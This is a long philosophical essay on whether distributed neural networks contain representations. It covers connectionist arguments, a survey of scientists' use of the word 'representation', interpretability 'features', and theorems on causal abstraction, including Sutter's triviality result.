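Knowledge can also be entangled in a network without loops. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that if certain connectionist models of memory are correct, people don't have beliefs as common sense understands them, though they don't claim that the models are correct.

According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense takes beliefs to be "functionally discrete" states that have meanings and cause other beliefs and behaviour. They call this view propositional modularity. On this view, someone can forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator without forgetting anything else. Or suppose Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. When the butler says that he spent the evening at the hotel and came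 back on the morning train, Clouseau infers that he is lying. Common sense assumes that there is a fact about whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small feedforward network to judge sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each proposition as a string of sixteen 0s and 1s, and trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly judged two propositions that weren't in its training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

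If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network's knowledge consists of 68 weights and 5 biases, which are constants added to a unit's total. Many of these numbers help produce each answer, and any one of them helps encode many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition caused a given output. They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Many of its weights differed from the first network's, and no identifiable part of it held the extra fact.

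One objection is that the belief that dogs have fur could be the pattern of activation that the proposition produces in the four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues reply that people keep beliefs for years without thinking about them, while the pattern exists only when the network receives that input. Critics could instead identify the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, but Ramsey and colleagues reply that such dispositions can't be separated from each other. According to common sense, Clouseau's belief about the train can be active while his belief about the hotel is idle, but nothing in the network corresponds to that difference.

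Ramsey and colleagues take a third objection more seriously. A word processor may scatter a sentence across many memory addresses, but someone who knows how the addresses are linked can delete that sentence without changing the others. The objection is that the network may also have a hidden code of this kind. They admit that they can't rule this out, and that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument. But they think critics should show that a hidden code is likely, not just possible.

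The input coding provides some separation, but not the kind that the paper's critics need. The first eight digits stand for the subject of a proposition and the last eight for the property attributed to it, so "dogs" always adds the same amount to a given hidden unit's total, and so does "have fur". These contributions can be calculated separately, which may help explain why the network could answer for new combinations. This is an inference from the published codes, not a point the paper makes. The coding still gives the network no separate part for the belief that dogs have fur.

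The argument may also be wrong about common sense. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of a book by Clark, Stich (1994) reports Clark's reply that ordinary talk of beliefs makes no claims about inner mechanisms. If Clark is right, no discovery about such mechanisms could show that there are no beliefs. Stich answers that what ordinary people assume about beliefs is an empirical question, which philosophers, including himself, had been trying to settle from the armchair.

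The argument concerns beliefs, which must meet stricter conditions than representations in general. Ramsey and colleagues say that both networks "store or represent the information that dogs have fur", but they object that neither network stores it as a separate item.

### Entangled units and separate variables

Wheeler's argument and the network example both depend on what counts as a part. The two-neuron code from the first section, with *a* and *b* now changing over time, shows how much this can matter. Suppose that at each step *a* falls to 90% of its previous value and *b* falls to 50%. Neither variable affects the other. But the activations of the two neurons change by these rules:

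new n1 = 0.7 × n1 + 0.2 × n2

new n2 = 0.2 × n1 + 0.7 × n2

Each neuron now affects the other at every step. If *a* starts at 3 and *b* at 1, the first neuron falls from 2.83 to 2.26 and the second rises from 1.41 to 1.56, although both *a* and *b* are falling. A researcher who treats the neurons as the parts finds mutual causation, but one who treats the directions for *a* and *b* as the parts finds two processes that don't interact. A network whose units are entangled therefore doesn't have to be entangled under every description, and researchers can search trained networks for modules that appear only after such a rotation of the axes.

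Some feedback is harder to remove. Suppose each step turns the point (n1, n2) by 30 degrees around the origin and moves it 10% closer. No pair of straight axes separates this into two independent processes, because the turn mixes any two directions. But the point's distance from the origin always shrinks by 10% and its angle always grows by 30 degrees, so the two change independently. If distances and angles can count as parts, this system isn't entangled either. So the more ways of re-describing a network we allow, the less we can rule out on the basis of its feedback.

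These illustrations don't come from Wheeler or his critics. They also leave out half of his definition, because their rules never change and he is most worried about parts whose contributions shift with context. A good description can sometimes account for such shifts. In the earlier example of two units that swap activations at every step, each unit's role keeps changing, but a description that tracks the swaps includes a single value that stays at 3. If the shifts depended on thousands of details of the context, a description that tracked them all might be as complicated as the network itself, and Wheeler would have a strong case. Even when we find independent variables, they are representations only if something uses them for the information they carry.

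### How much entanglement is too much

Wheeler describes the threat as a matter of degree. Modules become "progressively more difficult" to specify as reciprocal causation increases, and the phrase "dangerous levels" suggests a threshold. But Wheeler doesn't say in this argument where the threshold lies.

Suppose both neurons in the two-neuron system start at 1. A researcher who ignores the influence between them would predict that each falls to 0.7, but the true value is 0.9, an error of about 22%. If the influence had a strength of 0.01 instead of 0.2, the true value would be 0.71 and the error about 1.4%. Treating the neurons as modules is a poor approximation in the first case and a good one in the second, and there is no obvious strength in between at which the neurons stop being modules. If representation requires modules, it should presumably fade gradually too.

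Real systems can have a lot of feedback and still have identifiable parts. Bechtel gives the example of fermentation, in which cells break down sugar through a series of reactions. Some reactions use up molecules that others produce, so the process is full of loops. Biochemists nevertheless identified the individual reactions and the enzymes behind them. They also describe one molecule, ADP, as carrying the information that the cell needs more energy. For Bechtel, dividing a system's overall task into smaller tasks performed by particular parts is a working method that might fail in a given case. Zednik (2011) similarly argues that some explanations that use dynamical systems theory also describe mechanisms, and that researchers may be able to look for representations in them.

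Wheeler also needs more than a failed search for modules. He needs the stronger claim that the system has no stable roles to find.

### Loops in a transformer

All of these works except the 2022 paper predate transformers, so applying their arguments to today's language models is an inference. Bechtel reports a distinction between feedforward networks, which can be divided into successive layers, and recurrent ones, which may be better suited to dynamical analysis. A single pass through a standard transformer is feedforward. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a mechanism called attention lets the processing at each token draw on earlier ones. Within a single pass, signals run only from lower layers to higher ones. A unit in the third layer can affect one in the seventh, but not the reverse, so there is no reciprocal causation.

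The other part of Wheeler's worry, about context-sensitivity, still applies. A transformer computes from the text how much each position draws on the others, so one position may influence another strongly in one sentence and hardly at all in the next. In 2001, Wheeler summarized the threat, without mentioning loops, as causal contributions that are "massively context-sensitive and variable over time". A single pass through a transformer might fit that description. But a part can have a stable job even if its effects vary, as a sorting office does when it sends every letter to a different address. Whether the parts of a given transformer have such jobs is an empirical question.

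Generating text does bring back a loop, because each pass produces one token that the model reads as part of its input on the next pass. In the standard design, later tokens don't alter the activations at earlier positions. The model could also recompute those activations from the text, so the new token is the only new information that one pass gives to the next. A single token passed forward is more like Harvey's message from a sender to a receiver than like the dense, simultaneous feedback that worries Wheeler. A model that fed its hidden activations back into itself could carry much more information from one pass to the next.

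Influence in a transformer runs only forward in time, but this is weak evidence that the transformer escapes Wheeler's argument. If unravelling a loop into separate steps were enough to answer Wheeler, a recurrent network would escape the argument too, and so would the governor if someone recorded its state once a second. It matters more whether parts keep the same roles from one step to the next. A transformer uses the same weights on every pass, so its rules stay fixed, but fixed rules don't guarantee that any part has a role we can describe.

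The argument by Ramsey and colleagues doesn't require a network to have loops, so it applies to a transformer as directly as to their own small network. It would be much weaker if researchers could change one stored fact in a trained model without changing the others.

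## How scientists use the word "representation"

Philosophers who define representation often claim to be describing what scientists already mean by the word. In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), a podcast transcript, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Luis Favela recalls hearing colleagues say that everyone knows what neuroscientists mean by it. He and the philosopher Edouard Machery decided to check whether that was true.

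### Faces, houses and six descriptions

*Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) reports a survey that 736 people completed. Favela and Machery recruited participants through online advertisements and 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked. After exclusions, they analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, most of them in the United States.

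The study tested whether participants would apply the word "representation" to brain activity in imaginary experiments, without asking them to define it. In a typical story, volunteers look at alternating pictures of faces and houses while researchers record from the fusiform face area, a brain region known for its response to faces. Participants then rated six descriptions of the brain's response from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree): it "responds to" the faces, "processes" them, "carries information" about them, "represents" them, "is about" them or "identifies" them.

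In a survey, neuroscientists and psychologists accepted the terms "responds", "processes" and "carries information". For "represents", "is about" and "identifies", the average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". Most individual answers were also near the middle, so the average didn't result from strong agreement and strong disagreement cancelling out. Yet when asked whether cognition involves representations, a very large majority in all three fields surveyed said yes.

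Harvey, commenting online on Favela and Machery's *Precis* of the survey (2024), suggests that this agreement may be shallow. Some people who say yes treat representations as something familiar that explains cognition, while others treat them as something a theory of cognition has to explain.

### One neuron or a whole area

Favela and Machery also tested whether scientists expect to find representations at a particular scale. Some participants read that a microelectrode had recorded a single neuron, while others read that a brain scanner had measured the whole fusiform face area.

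The choice between a neuron and an area made almost no difference to the ratings. It explained at most 0.1% of the variation, while the choice among the six descriptions explained about 20%. The difference between neuron and area fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), and well short of the stricter threshold of 0.005 that Favela and Machery had set in advance. When they analysed neuroscientists and psychologists separately, they found no sign of an effect in either group.

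Favela and Machery conclude that the scientists' concept doesn't specify whether a representation would be a neuron, a population of neurons or a "distributed network of populations". The last option goes beyond their evidence, because nobody rated a distributed network in this part of the survey. Both versions of the story described activity with a clear location, in a region with a well-known function. A brain area is much larger than a neuron, but it is still one bounded place. Favela and Machery even cite a 1997 paper by Kanwisher and colleagues whose title calls the fusiform face area a module.

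A survey of attitudes to distributed states would need a different scenario, perhaps one describing 200 neurons scattered over several regions. No single neuron would track faces reliably, and all would respond to other things too, but a weighted sum of their activity would distinguish faces from houses every time. Given the existing result, "represents" would plausibly get a neutral rating again. That wouldn't amount to approval, since scientists who are equally unsure whether a neuron or a brain area represents faces haven't endorsed either claim.

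### Selectivity, function and error

Another part of the survey tested a case closer to distributed coding. Some participants read that the area responded only to faces, and others read that it also responded to houses. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when the area responded only to faces, though the effect was fairly small (0.3 standard deviations). The effect was smaller among neuroscientists and not statistically significant.

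Favela and Machery infer that, for psychologists, a brain state can't be a representation if different types of stimulus cause it. A modest shift in average ratings doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The requirement would also have odd results for a distributed code, because whether the code is selective depends on what counts as the state. In the two-neuron code from the first section, each neuron would fail the requirement, but the combination that tracks the distance to the wall would pass.

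The survey also bears on the idea that a representation needs a user. Some participants learned only that the area's activity correlated with faces, while others also learned that the area was part of a wider network. This made no detectable difference to their ratings of "represents". But being connected to a network is weaker than being used by it, since a heater can be wired to a thermometer without responding to the reading. Baker, in a *Commentary* on the survey, proposes a sharper test, in which the network is either small and unique to one species or large with a long evolutionary history. Scientists might be more willing to call the activity a representation if they thought it had a biological purpose.

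In the last story, the area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house. Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would call this a misrepresentation, but neuroscientists and psychologists tended to disagree. Philosophers were less reluctant to call it one. Favela and Machery conclude that scientists don't separate representations from natural signs. A natural sign, such as smoke from a fire, can't be wrong about what it indicates, whereas a representation, such as a map of a city, can be wrong about what it represents.

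A simpler explanation, suggested by a reader of the 2024 summary, is that scientists may want to know much more about what a brain area is doing before they call its response a mistake. Machery replied that the data can't exclude this, although he thought the area's well-known role in face processing counted against it. The result still shows that a philosopher who makes the possibility of error a condition of representation can't simply claim to be reporting scientific usage, but it doesn't show that scientists think brain states can't misrepresent.

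### Is sorting all that a concept does?

Richmond (2023) accepts that scientists are unsure which brain activity to call a representation, but denies that this makes the concept useless. Richmond compares them to disinformation researchers, who borrow models from the study of viruses. Asking those researchers whether a false news story is a virus would reveal little about how the comparison helps their work. Richmond also suspects that some respondents were cautious because the questions came from philosophers, who are known to be particular about the word.

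*Experimental philosophy of science* (2026) develops the same objection and describes experiments that could replace the survey. Researchers could prompt two groups of scientists to think of a system in different terms, then compare how well each group performs a scientific task. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo has done similar work with laypeople. She described a simple system to them either by its functions or by its mechanism, and the two groups assigned causal responsibility within it differently. A similar study of "representation" could show whether the word helps anyone predict or explain what a network does.

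In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa defend the vagueness of the term. Nobody yet knows whether the activity of single neurons, dynamical processes or properties of whole networks will explain abilities such as memory, so they think it would be premature to define representation as any one of these. If they are right, it is sensible for scientists to have no fixed expectation about scale. But their defence works only if further research can eventually answer the question, and a commenter on their post objects that no number of measured correlations will determine what a brain state means.

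The neurologist John Krakauer is much less tolerant. In the podcast discussion, he points out that nobody studying the stretch reflex says a muscle spindle "represents" a limb's position, though researchers use the word for the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex. Krakauer thinks they use it there because the tasks are more cognitive, and that it makes them seem closer to explaining thought than they are. Machery replies that a computer analysis of published papers could test the claim about usage.

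### What to do with an unclear word

In their joint work, Favela and Machery have become more relaxed about the problem. They called an early version of their paper *The Untenable Status Quo* (2022). In the published version, they presented two remedies, reforming the concept or eliminating it, and didn't choose between them. By 2024 they doubted that either would work, because scientists pay little attention to philosophers' definitions and the word is probably too common to remove. They added the option of accepting an imprecise concept, as biologists do with "gene", because a loose term can help people in different fields talk to each other. Krakauer, in *Where did real representations go?*, says that in a later article the pair argue that scientists should encourage imprecision as well as tolerate it.

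By 2025 Machery and Favela no longer agreed. Machery told Middlebrooks that science often makes progress when ideas move between fields through equivocation, and that he no longer believed philosophers should impose precise meanings on scientific terms. Favela would rather get rid of the word "representation". He asks why, if its meaning varies between papers, scientists don't just say which thing they mean.

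If we adopted Favela's proposal, we could still ask whether a state of a distributed network meets each of the three conditions for representation, and answer without using the word.

### What people call a representation in machine learning

The survey provides little evidence about artificial networks, because Favela and Machery decided not to recruit computer scientists and excluded the few cognitive scientists who took part. Harvey pointed out that the survey included no AI researchers, and Machery accepted this as a limitation.

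The philosopher Rosa Cao, another guest on the podcast, says researchers with a background in computer science call any activation in a deep network a representation, whether or not anything later uses it. She also describes a joint project to catalogue the uses of the word, and says all of them require a representation to be used and usable. These remarks seem to conflict, unless the catalogue leaves out the most casual uses.

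Harvey thinks the habit affects which networks get built. In his view, researchers who talk of representations tend to design feedforward pipelines, while a minority who avoid such talk build recurrent networks that run in real time. If he is right, some of the sender-and-receiver structure in artificial networks is there because their designers expected it, and shouldn't be treated as a discovery about how intelligent systems must work.

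Scientists do call distributed states representations, and "distributed representations" is a standard phrase. But their usage can't show that they are right to do so. Chemists once agreed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, which didn't exist. Harvey and Wheeler want to know whether a state functions as a representation, and a researcher who calls every activation a representation hasn't answered them. Scientists' hesitation doesn't support Harvey and Wheeler either, because nobody in the survey gave a lack of modules as the reason for it.

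### Two meanings of "feature"

Interpretability researchers use "feature" for both vehicles and contents. A 2026 post by Mallory on language models uses it both ways. "Features" are first properties of the input data that a network learns from, and a paragraph later they are states inside the model, namely directions in state space that carry content. Mallory's meaning is clear from context, but shorter statements without that context can mislead.

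Suppose researchers give a language model 100 French sentences and 100 English ones. In the sixth layer, they find a direction along which every French sentence scores above 5 and every English sentence scores below 1. They report that "the French feature is in layer 6".

The claim about location is well supported, because activity along one direction in that layer separates the two sets of sentences. But the report also seems to claim that the model represents the sentences as French, which the experiment doesn't establish. If all the French sentences contained accented letters and none of the English ones did, the direction might track accents. Its content would then be different, even though the layer, the direction and all 200 scores would be the same. A score of 6 for a Portuguese sentence with accents would be a mistake if the direction means *French*, but correct if it means *accented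 letters*.

The same ambiguity can make a network seem to represent less than it does. If no neuron in layer 6 responded only to French, the researchers might report that the model "has no French feature". A reader who took "feature" to mean a property of the text might wrongly conclude that the model can't tell French from English.

### Medium and format

Even a correct account of where activity occurs and what it correlates with leaves out how the network uses that activity. Mallory distinguishes a representation's medium, which is whatever can vary, from its format, which consists of the variations that affect the network's operations. In the two-neuron robot, the medium has two dimensions because each neuron can vary independently, but the format for braking has one because the brakes respond only to n1 + n2. Adding a third neuron with no effect on the rest of the robot would enlarge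 the medium without changing the format.

This distinction matters when researchers find a pattern in state space. Suppose a model's activations for the names of cities form a rough map, with Paris closer to Brussels than to Athens. On Mallory's account, the distances between activations represent distances between cities only if some operation in the model uses them.

Mallory thinks transformers have such operations. An attention head, one of several copies of the attention mechanism in a layer, compares activations at different positions in the text. It first adjusts them using learned weights, then multiplies matching numbers and adds up the products. If the adjusted activations are (3, 1) at the first position, (2, 2) at the second and (−1, 3) at the third, the first position's scores with the other two are 8 and 0, so it takes more information from the second than from the third. Mallory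 argues that a basic recurrent network compresses its information into one hidden state and has no operation that compares activations in this way.

The score of 8 depends on a relation between two positions, and neither position's activations contain that relation. If such relations can be vehicles, researchers who examine one position at a time will miss them. Mallory assumes that networks can represent things and asks what form the representations take, so the post doesn't rebut the view that a representation needs a module to use it. But it gives researchers something definite to look for, an operation whose result changes when the relation changes.

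## Theorems about matching algorithms to networks

One can study what a network does with a state by comparing the network with an algorithm that has that state as an explicit variable. The theory of causal abstraction makes this comparison precise. Each variable in the algorithm must correspond to something in the network, but versions of the theory differ on whether it must have a location.

### Causal models and interventions

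A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. Circuits, computer programs and neural networks can all be written this way. The four-input circuit from the first section, which comes from Geiger and colleagues, is a causal model for a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. According to the studies they cite, humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons haven't learned it.

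The circuit M has four binary inputs, A1 to A4. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 match and 0 if they differ. The same rule gives B2 from A3 and A4, and the output C from B1 and B2. This rule is called XNOR, and its opposite, which gives 1 when two values differ, is called XOR.

An intervention replaces a variable's rule, in the simplest case with a constant. If an experimenter fixes B1 at 0, it stays at 0 whatever the first two inputs are. More complex interventions give the variable a new rule or make it depend on different variables. An interchange intervention fixes a variable at the value it would have on some other input. For example, on the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0. On 1, 0, 0, 0, B1 is 0. If the experimenter runs the first input again with B1 fixed at that 0, B1 and B2 match and C becomes 1.

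An algorithm H abstracts a network L if one can translate the network's states into the algorithm's states, and interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm, so that the results always agree:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here Lᵢ is the network after intervention i, Run gives the values of all the variables, τ translates states, and ω translates interventions. Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as running the algorithm under the translated intervention. This relation is called an exact transformation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that it guarantees that the two models agree, but not that each of the algorithm's variables has a location in the network.

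### A set of neurons for each variable

Constructive abstraction also requires each variable in the algorithm to have its own set of neurons, whose activations alone determine the variable's value. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) makes explicit that these sets must not overlap. Some neurons may belong to no set. This is a strict spatial form of the locatability condition, since one can point to the neurons that hold B1 and to different neurons that hold B2.

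The small network from the first section meets this condition. Two units in its first middle layer take the differences between A1 and A2, and the other two do the same for A3 and A4. Let p be the sum of the first two units and q the sum of the other two, so that p is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and likewise for q. The next layer computes p − q, q − p, p and q, replacing negative results with zero, as the first layer does. The output unit adds these four numbers with weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, and also replaces a negative total with zero. C is 1 if the output is zero and 0 if it is positive.

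| Inputs | First middle layer | Second middle layer | Output | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the last two weights are printed as +0.99, their minus signs are missing. With +0.99, the bottom row would give an output of 1.98, and the network would wrongly classify two mismatched pairs as different from each other. Weights of exactly −1 would also fail, because the two middle rows would give 0.

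B1 corresponds to the first two units of the first middle layer and is 1 if their activations are equal and 0 otherwise. B2 corresponds to the other two units in the same way, and the second middle layer corresponds to nothing in M. To test the match, an experimenter can run the network on the input 1, 1, 1, 0 and replace the first two units' activations with the ones they have on 1, 0, 0, 0. The first middle layer changes from 0, 0, 1, 0 to 1, 0, 1, 0, so p and q are both 1, the output falls from 0.01 to 0, and C changes from 0 to 1. M gave the same result above.

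The match holds only for activations that the network can produce. If an experimenter forces both of the first two units to 1, which no input does, their activations are equal, so B1 should be 1. But p is now 2, and if the second pair matches, the output is 0.02 and C is 0, whereas M would output 1. Geiger and colleagues allow for this by leaving the translation undefined for such states.

### Re-describing the neurons first

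Trained networks rarely divide this way. When Geiger and others trained a network on the same-or-different task, they found no separate sets of neurons for B1 and B2, but they found both variables after rotating the axes of the state space. They therefore use a more permissive relation, abstraction under translation. A researcher first re-describes the network with an invertible map, which matches the states of the old variables one-to-one with states of the new ones. The new variables must then divide into separate sets, one for each variable in the algorithm.

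In the two-neuron code, for example, no constructive abstraction gives *a* and *b* a neuron each, but a change of coordinates gives each its own coordinate. The definition requires a place in the new description, and whether that counts as a place in the network depends on which maps are allowed.

| Relation | What each variable needs | Locatability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Nothing of its own | None |
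| Constructive abstraction | Its own set of neurons | In space |
| Translation, one map per layer | Its own coordinates within a layer | In time: one stage of processing |
| Translation, any map | Its own coordinates | None in the original network |

The third row is a version discussed below. In a feedforward network, a layer is a stage of processing, so a variable in one layer is bounded in time even if it involves every neuron in that layer.

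### What carries the variable in M*

The alternative circuit from the first section, M*, shows how far translation can go. Its variable D1 is the same as B1, D2 computes the final answer directly from the four inputs, and the output C copies D2.

| First pair | Second pair | B1 | B2 | D1 | D2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| same | different | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
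| different | same | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| different | different | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No single variable in M* holds B2, but B2 is 1 exactly when D1 and D2 agree. XNOR(D1, D2) therefore recovers it, and the translation from M* to M is invertible.

In M, fixing B1 at 0 doesn't change B2 and makes C the opposite of B2, so C is 1 when A3 and A4 differ. Getting the same effect in M* requires fixing D1 at 0 and also replacing D2's rule with XOR(A3, A4). On the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, this makes D1 equal to 0 and D2 equal to 1, so C is 1. XNOR(D1, D2) is still 0, as it should be, because the last two inputs still differ. The operation that Geiger and colleagues print for this case, fixing D1 at 1 and giving D2 the rule XNOR(A3, A4), appears to be the one for fixing B1 at 1. Fixing B2 at 0 also requires a new rule for D2, not a constant, because D2 must always take the opposite value to D1.

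It is hard to say what in M* represents that the first two inputs match. D1 carries exactly this information, but nothing in the circuit reads it, so changing D1 alone never changes the output. Treating D1 and D2 together as the vehicle doesn't help much, since the value to write into D2 depends on the last two inputs. Geiger and colleagues treat the operation itself as the vehicle. They suggest that the circuit represents the first two inputs as the same when performing the operation for "same" would not change its behaviour. On the input 1, 1, 1, 0, that operation sets D1 to 1 and D2 to 0, which are the values they already have.

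The two-neuron robot has no single neuron for the distance, just as M* has no single location for B1, but the robot has a later unit that combines its two neurons. M* has no part that combines D1 with D2. In M, the output depends on a comparison between B1 and B2, whereas in M* that comparison appears only in the translation. If a representation has to be used, the missing comparison is a better reason to deny that M* represents B1 than the lack of a single location.

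An interventionist, who thinks that explaining something means knowing what would happen if you changed it, can reply that the operations give complete control over M*. They also behave as interventions should, since an experimenter can perform the operations for B1 and B2 in either order without one disturbing the other.

### Sutter's theorem

How much the definition rules out depends on which translations it permits. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if it permits all of them, it rules out almost nothing. They use a separate invertible function for each layer, which they call an alignment map. Their theorem says that for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, there are alignment maps under which the algorithm abstracts the network. The assumptions are:

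1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. Digital images and strings of text qualify.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some pattern of activations in that layer would make the network prefer that answer outright, with no tie.
4. The network is large and deep enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
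5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

The set-up requires the algorithm to be deterministic, have no loops, and solve the same task as the network. The interventions must be "input-restricted", meaning they use only values that arise from real inputs or from earlier input-restricted interventions. The proof also assumes that the network's output changes continuously with its activations.

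By the theorem, if a network solves a task, then every algorithm for that task fits it, however differently those algorithms work inside. This is narrower than the slogan that any algorithm fits any network. It doesn't imply that a network trained to recognise faces also plays chess, and it doesn't cover a random network that can't do the task, although Sutter and colleagues found close matches in experiments with such networks too.

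Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable for modern networks. They prove, ignoring computer rounding, that a transformer with random starting weights meets the second with probability 1. The third can fail in a language model with a large vocabulary, because there may be words that the model can never rank first. Research that Sutter and colleagues cite suggests this is rare.

The second assumption matters a great deal, and the small network violates it. Its first middle layer keeps only the differences within each pair, so it has the same activations for 0, 0, 0, 0 as for 1, 1, 0, 0. Consider an algorithm that copies A1 into a variable P and then works out the answer from P and the other inputs. On 0, 0, 0, 0, the answer is 1. If an experimenter replaces P with its value on 1, 1, 0, 0, the algorithm computes the answer for 1, 0, 0, 0, which is 0. But the same replacement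 in the network's middle layers changes nothing, since the activations are identical, so the network still outputs 1. No alignment map can make the network match this algorithm. Some algorithms therefore can't be matched to a network that discards information, though it may be possible to match any algorithm to a network that keeps all of it.

### How the proof works

The proof goes through the network one layer at a time. To see the main idea, suppose a network solves the same-or-different task and meets all five assumptions, and we want to match M to a layer with three neurons. One new coordinate will stand for B1, another will stand for B2, and the third is spare.

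The sixteen possible inputs can be numbered from 0 to 15 by reading them as binary numbers. Because each input produces different activations, an alignment map can set all three coordinates to the number of the input that produced them. The input 0, 0, 1, 0 becomes (2, 2, 2), and 1, 0, 0, 0 becomes (8, 8, 8). Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so a lookup table can read B1 from the first coordinate and B2 from the second. The same coordinates would work equally well for any other variables that depend on the input.

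An interchange intervention mixes these numbers. If an experimenter runs the network on input 2 and takes B1 from input 8, the new state is (8, 2, 2). No input produces that state, so the map can match it with almost any pattern of activations. In M, B1 and B2 are now both 0, so the answer should be 1. By the third assumption, some pattern of activations makes the network output 1. Because the output changes continuously, infinitely many nearby patterns do too, and the map can match (8, 2, 2) with one it hasn't used. The map matches every other mixture in the same way.

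Three coordinates, each set by any of sixteen inputs, give 4,096 combinations. Sixteen of them occur naturally, and the map has to use M to assign the other 4,080. When an experimenter intervenes, the network will give exactly the answers M predicts, but those answers were built into the map. An algorithm with different variables would need a different map, and the network would match that algorithm just as well.

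The spare coordinate preserves the information needed to compute any further variables the algorithm has in later layers. The general proof also allows an infinite list of inputs, because there are more real numbers than items on any list and so there are always unused values for the map to assign.

### Putnam, Searle and Chalmers

Philosophers had encountered a version of this problem long before. On one early theory, a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that their steps match. Geiger and colleagues trace this idea to a 1967 paper by Hilary Putnam. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 attacked naive forms of it with "triviality arguments", which concern how easily such mappings can be found.

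Suppose a rock passes through the physical states r1, r2, r3 and r4 in four successive seconds, and a simple machine passes through the states P, Q, P and Q. If r1 and r3 count as P, and r2 and r4 count as Q, the rock goes through the same steps as the machine. This mapping matches only whole states, not their parts, and it doesn't specify what would have happened if the rock had been in a different state.

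David Chalmers responded in the 1990s with a stricter condition for computations whose states have several components. On his account, a physical system carries out such a computation only if it divides into parts that correspond to the components, and the causal relations among the parts mirror those in the computation. There is no reason to think the rock has such parts.

Geiger and colleagues regard Sutter's theorem as a stronger triviality argument that plausibly affects every causal account proposed so far, because the mappings in the theorem respect what would happen under interventions. Chalmers's account may be less vulnerable than this suggests. In the theorem, each variable corresponds to a coordinate that can depend on every neuron in a layer. If Chalmers's "parts" have to be separate pieces of the system, they correspond to sets of neurons, and his account needs constructive abstraction,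 which the theorem doesn't show to be trivial.

This is probably the best argument for a spatial locatability condition, since requiring variables to be in separate places prevents triviality. But under that condition, a network whose variables are spread over shared neurons implements hardly any algorithm, even if a simple rotation would reveal one. Other restrictions on the maps might also prevent triviality while excluding fewer of these networks.

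### Allowing only linear maps

The most popular restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues say that this removes the problem, at least in the form their theorem gives it. In the three-neuron example, a linear map has nine adjustable numbers, far too few to store an arbitrary table of 4,080 answers. Linear maps also have some appeal because, if a variable lies along a direction, a unit in the next layer can read it with its usual weighted sum.

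But the restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, and researchers want to find out whether they do. Geiger and colleagues cite a counterexample in small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position in the sequence as an order of magnitude. They knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues think there is already strong evidence of non-linear storage in neural networks, including a study that found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Geiger and colleagues cite the same study as evidence of linear features with more than one dimension. The two papers disagree partly because they use "linear" differently. A circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can isolate the plane, but no single direction gives the day.

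Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron's value is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Elsewhere in the same layer, a direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

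Here is a made-up numerical example of what can go wrong. Let g be the activation of the idle neuron and s the position along the direction that controls the verb, with a plural verb when s is above 0. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so let s be −0.5 for each. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives u = (g + s)/√2 and v = (g − s)/√2. If an experimenter runs the model on "the man" and replaces u with its value on "the woman", g becomes 0 and s becomes +0.5, so the model produces a plural verb. The model then appears to use the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", which competent English speakers don't do.

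Only the map connects the neuron that carries the information, which the model doesn't use, to the direction that affects the output, which doesn't carry the information. The three conditions for representation are therefore not all met, because the model never uses the information.

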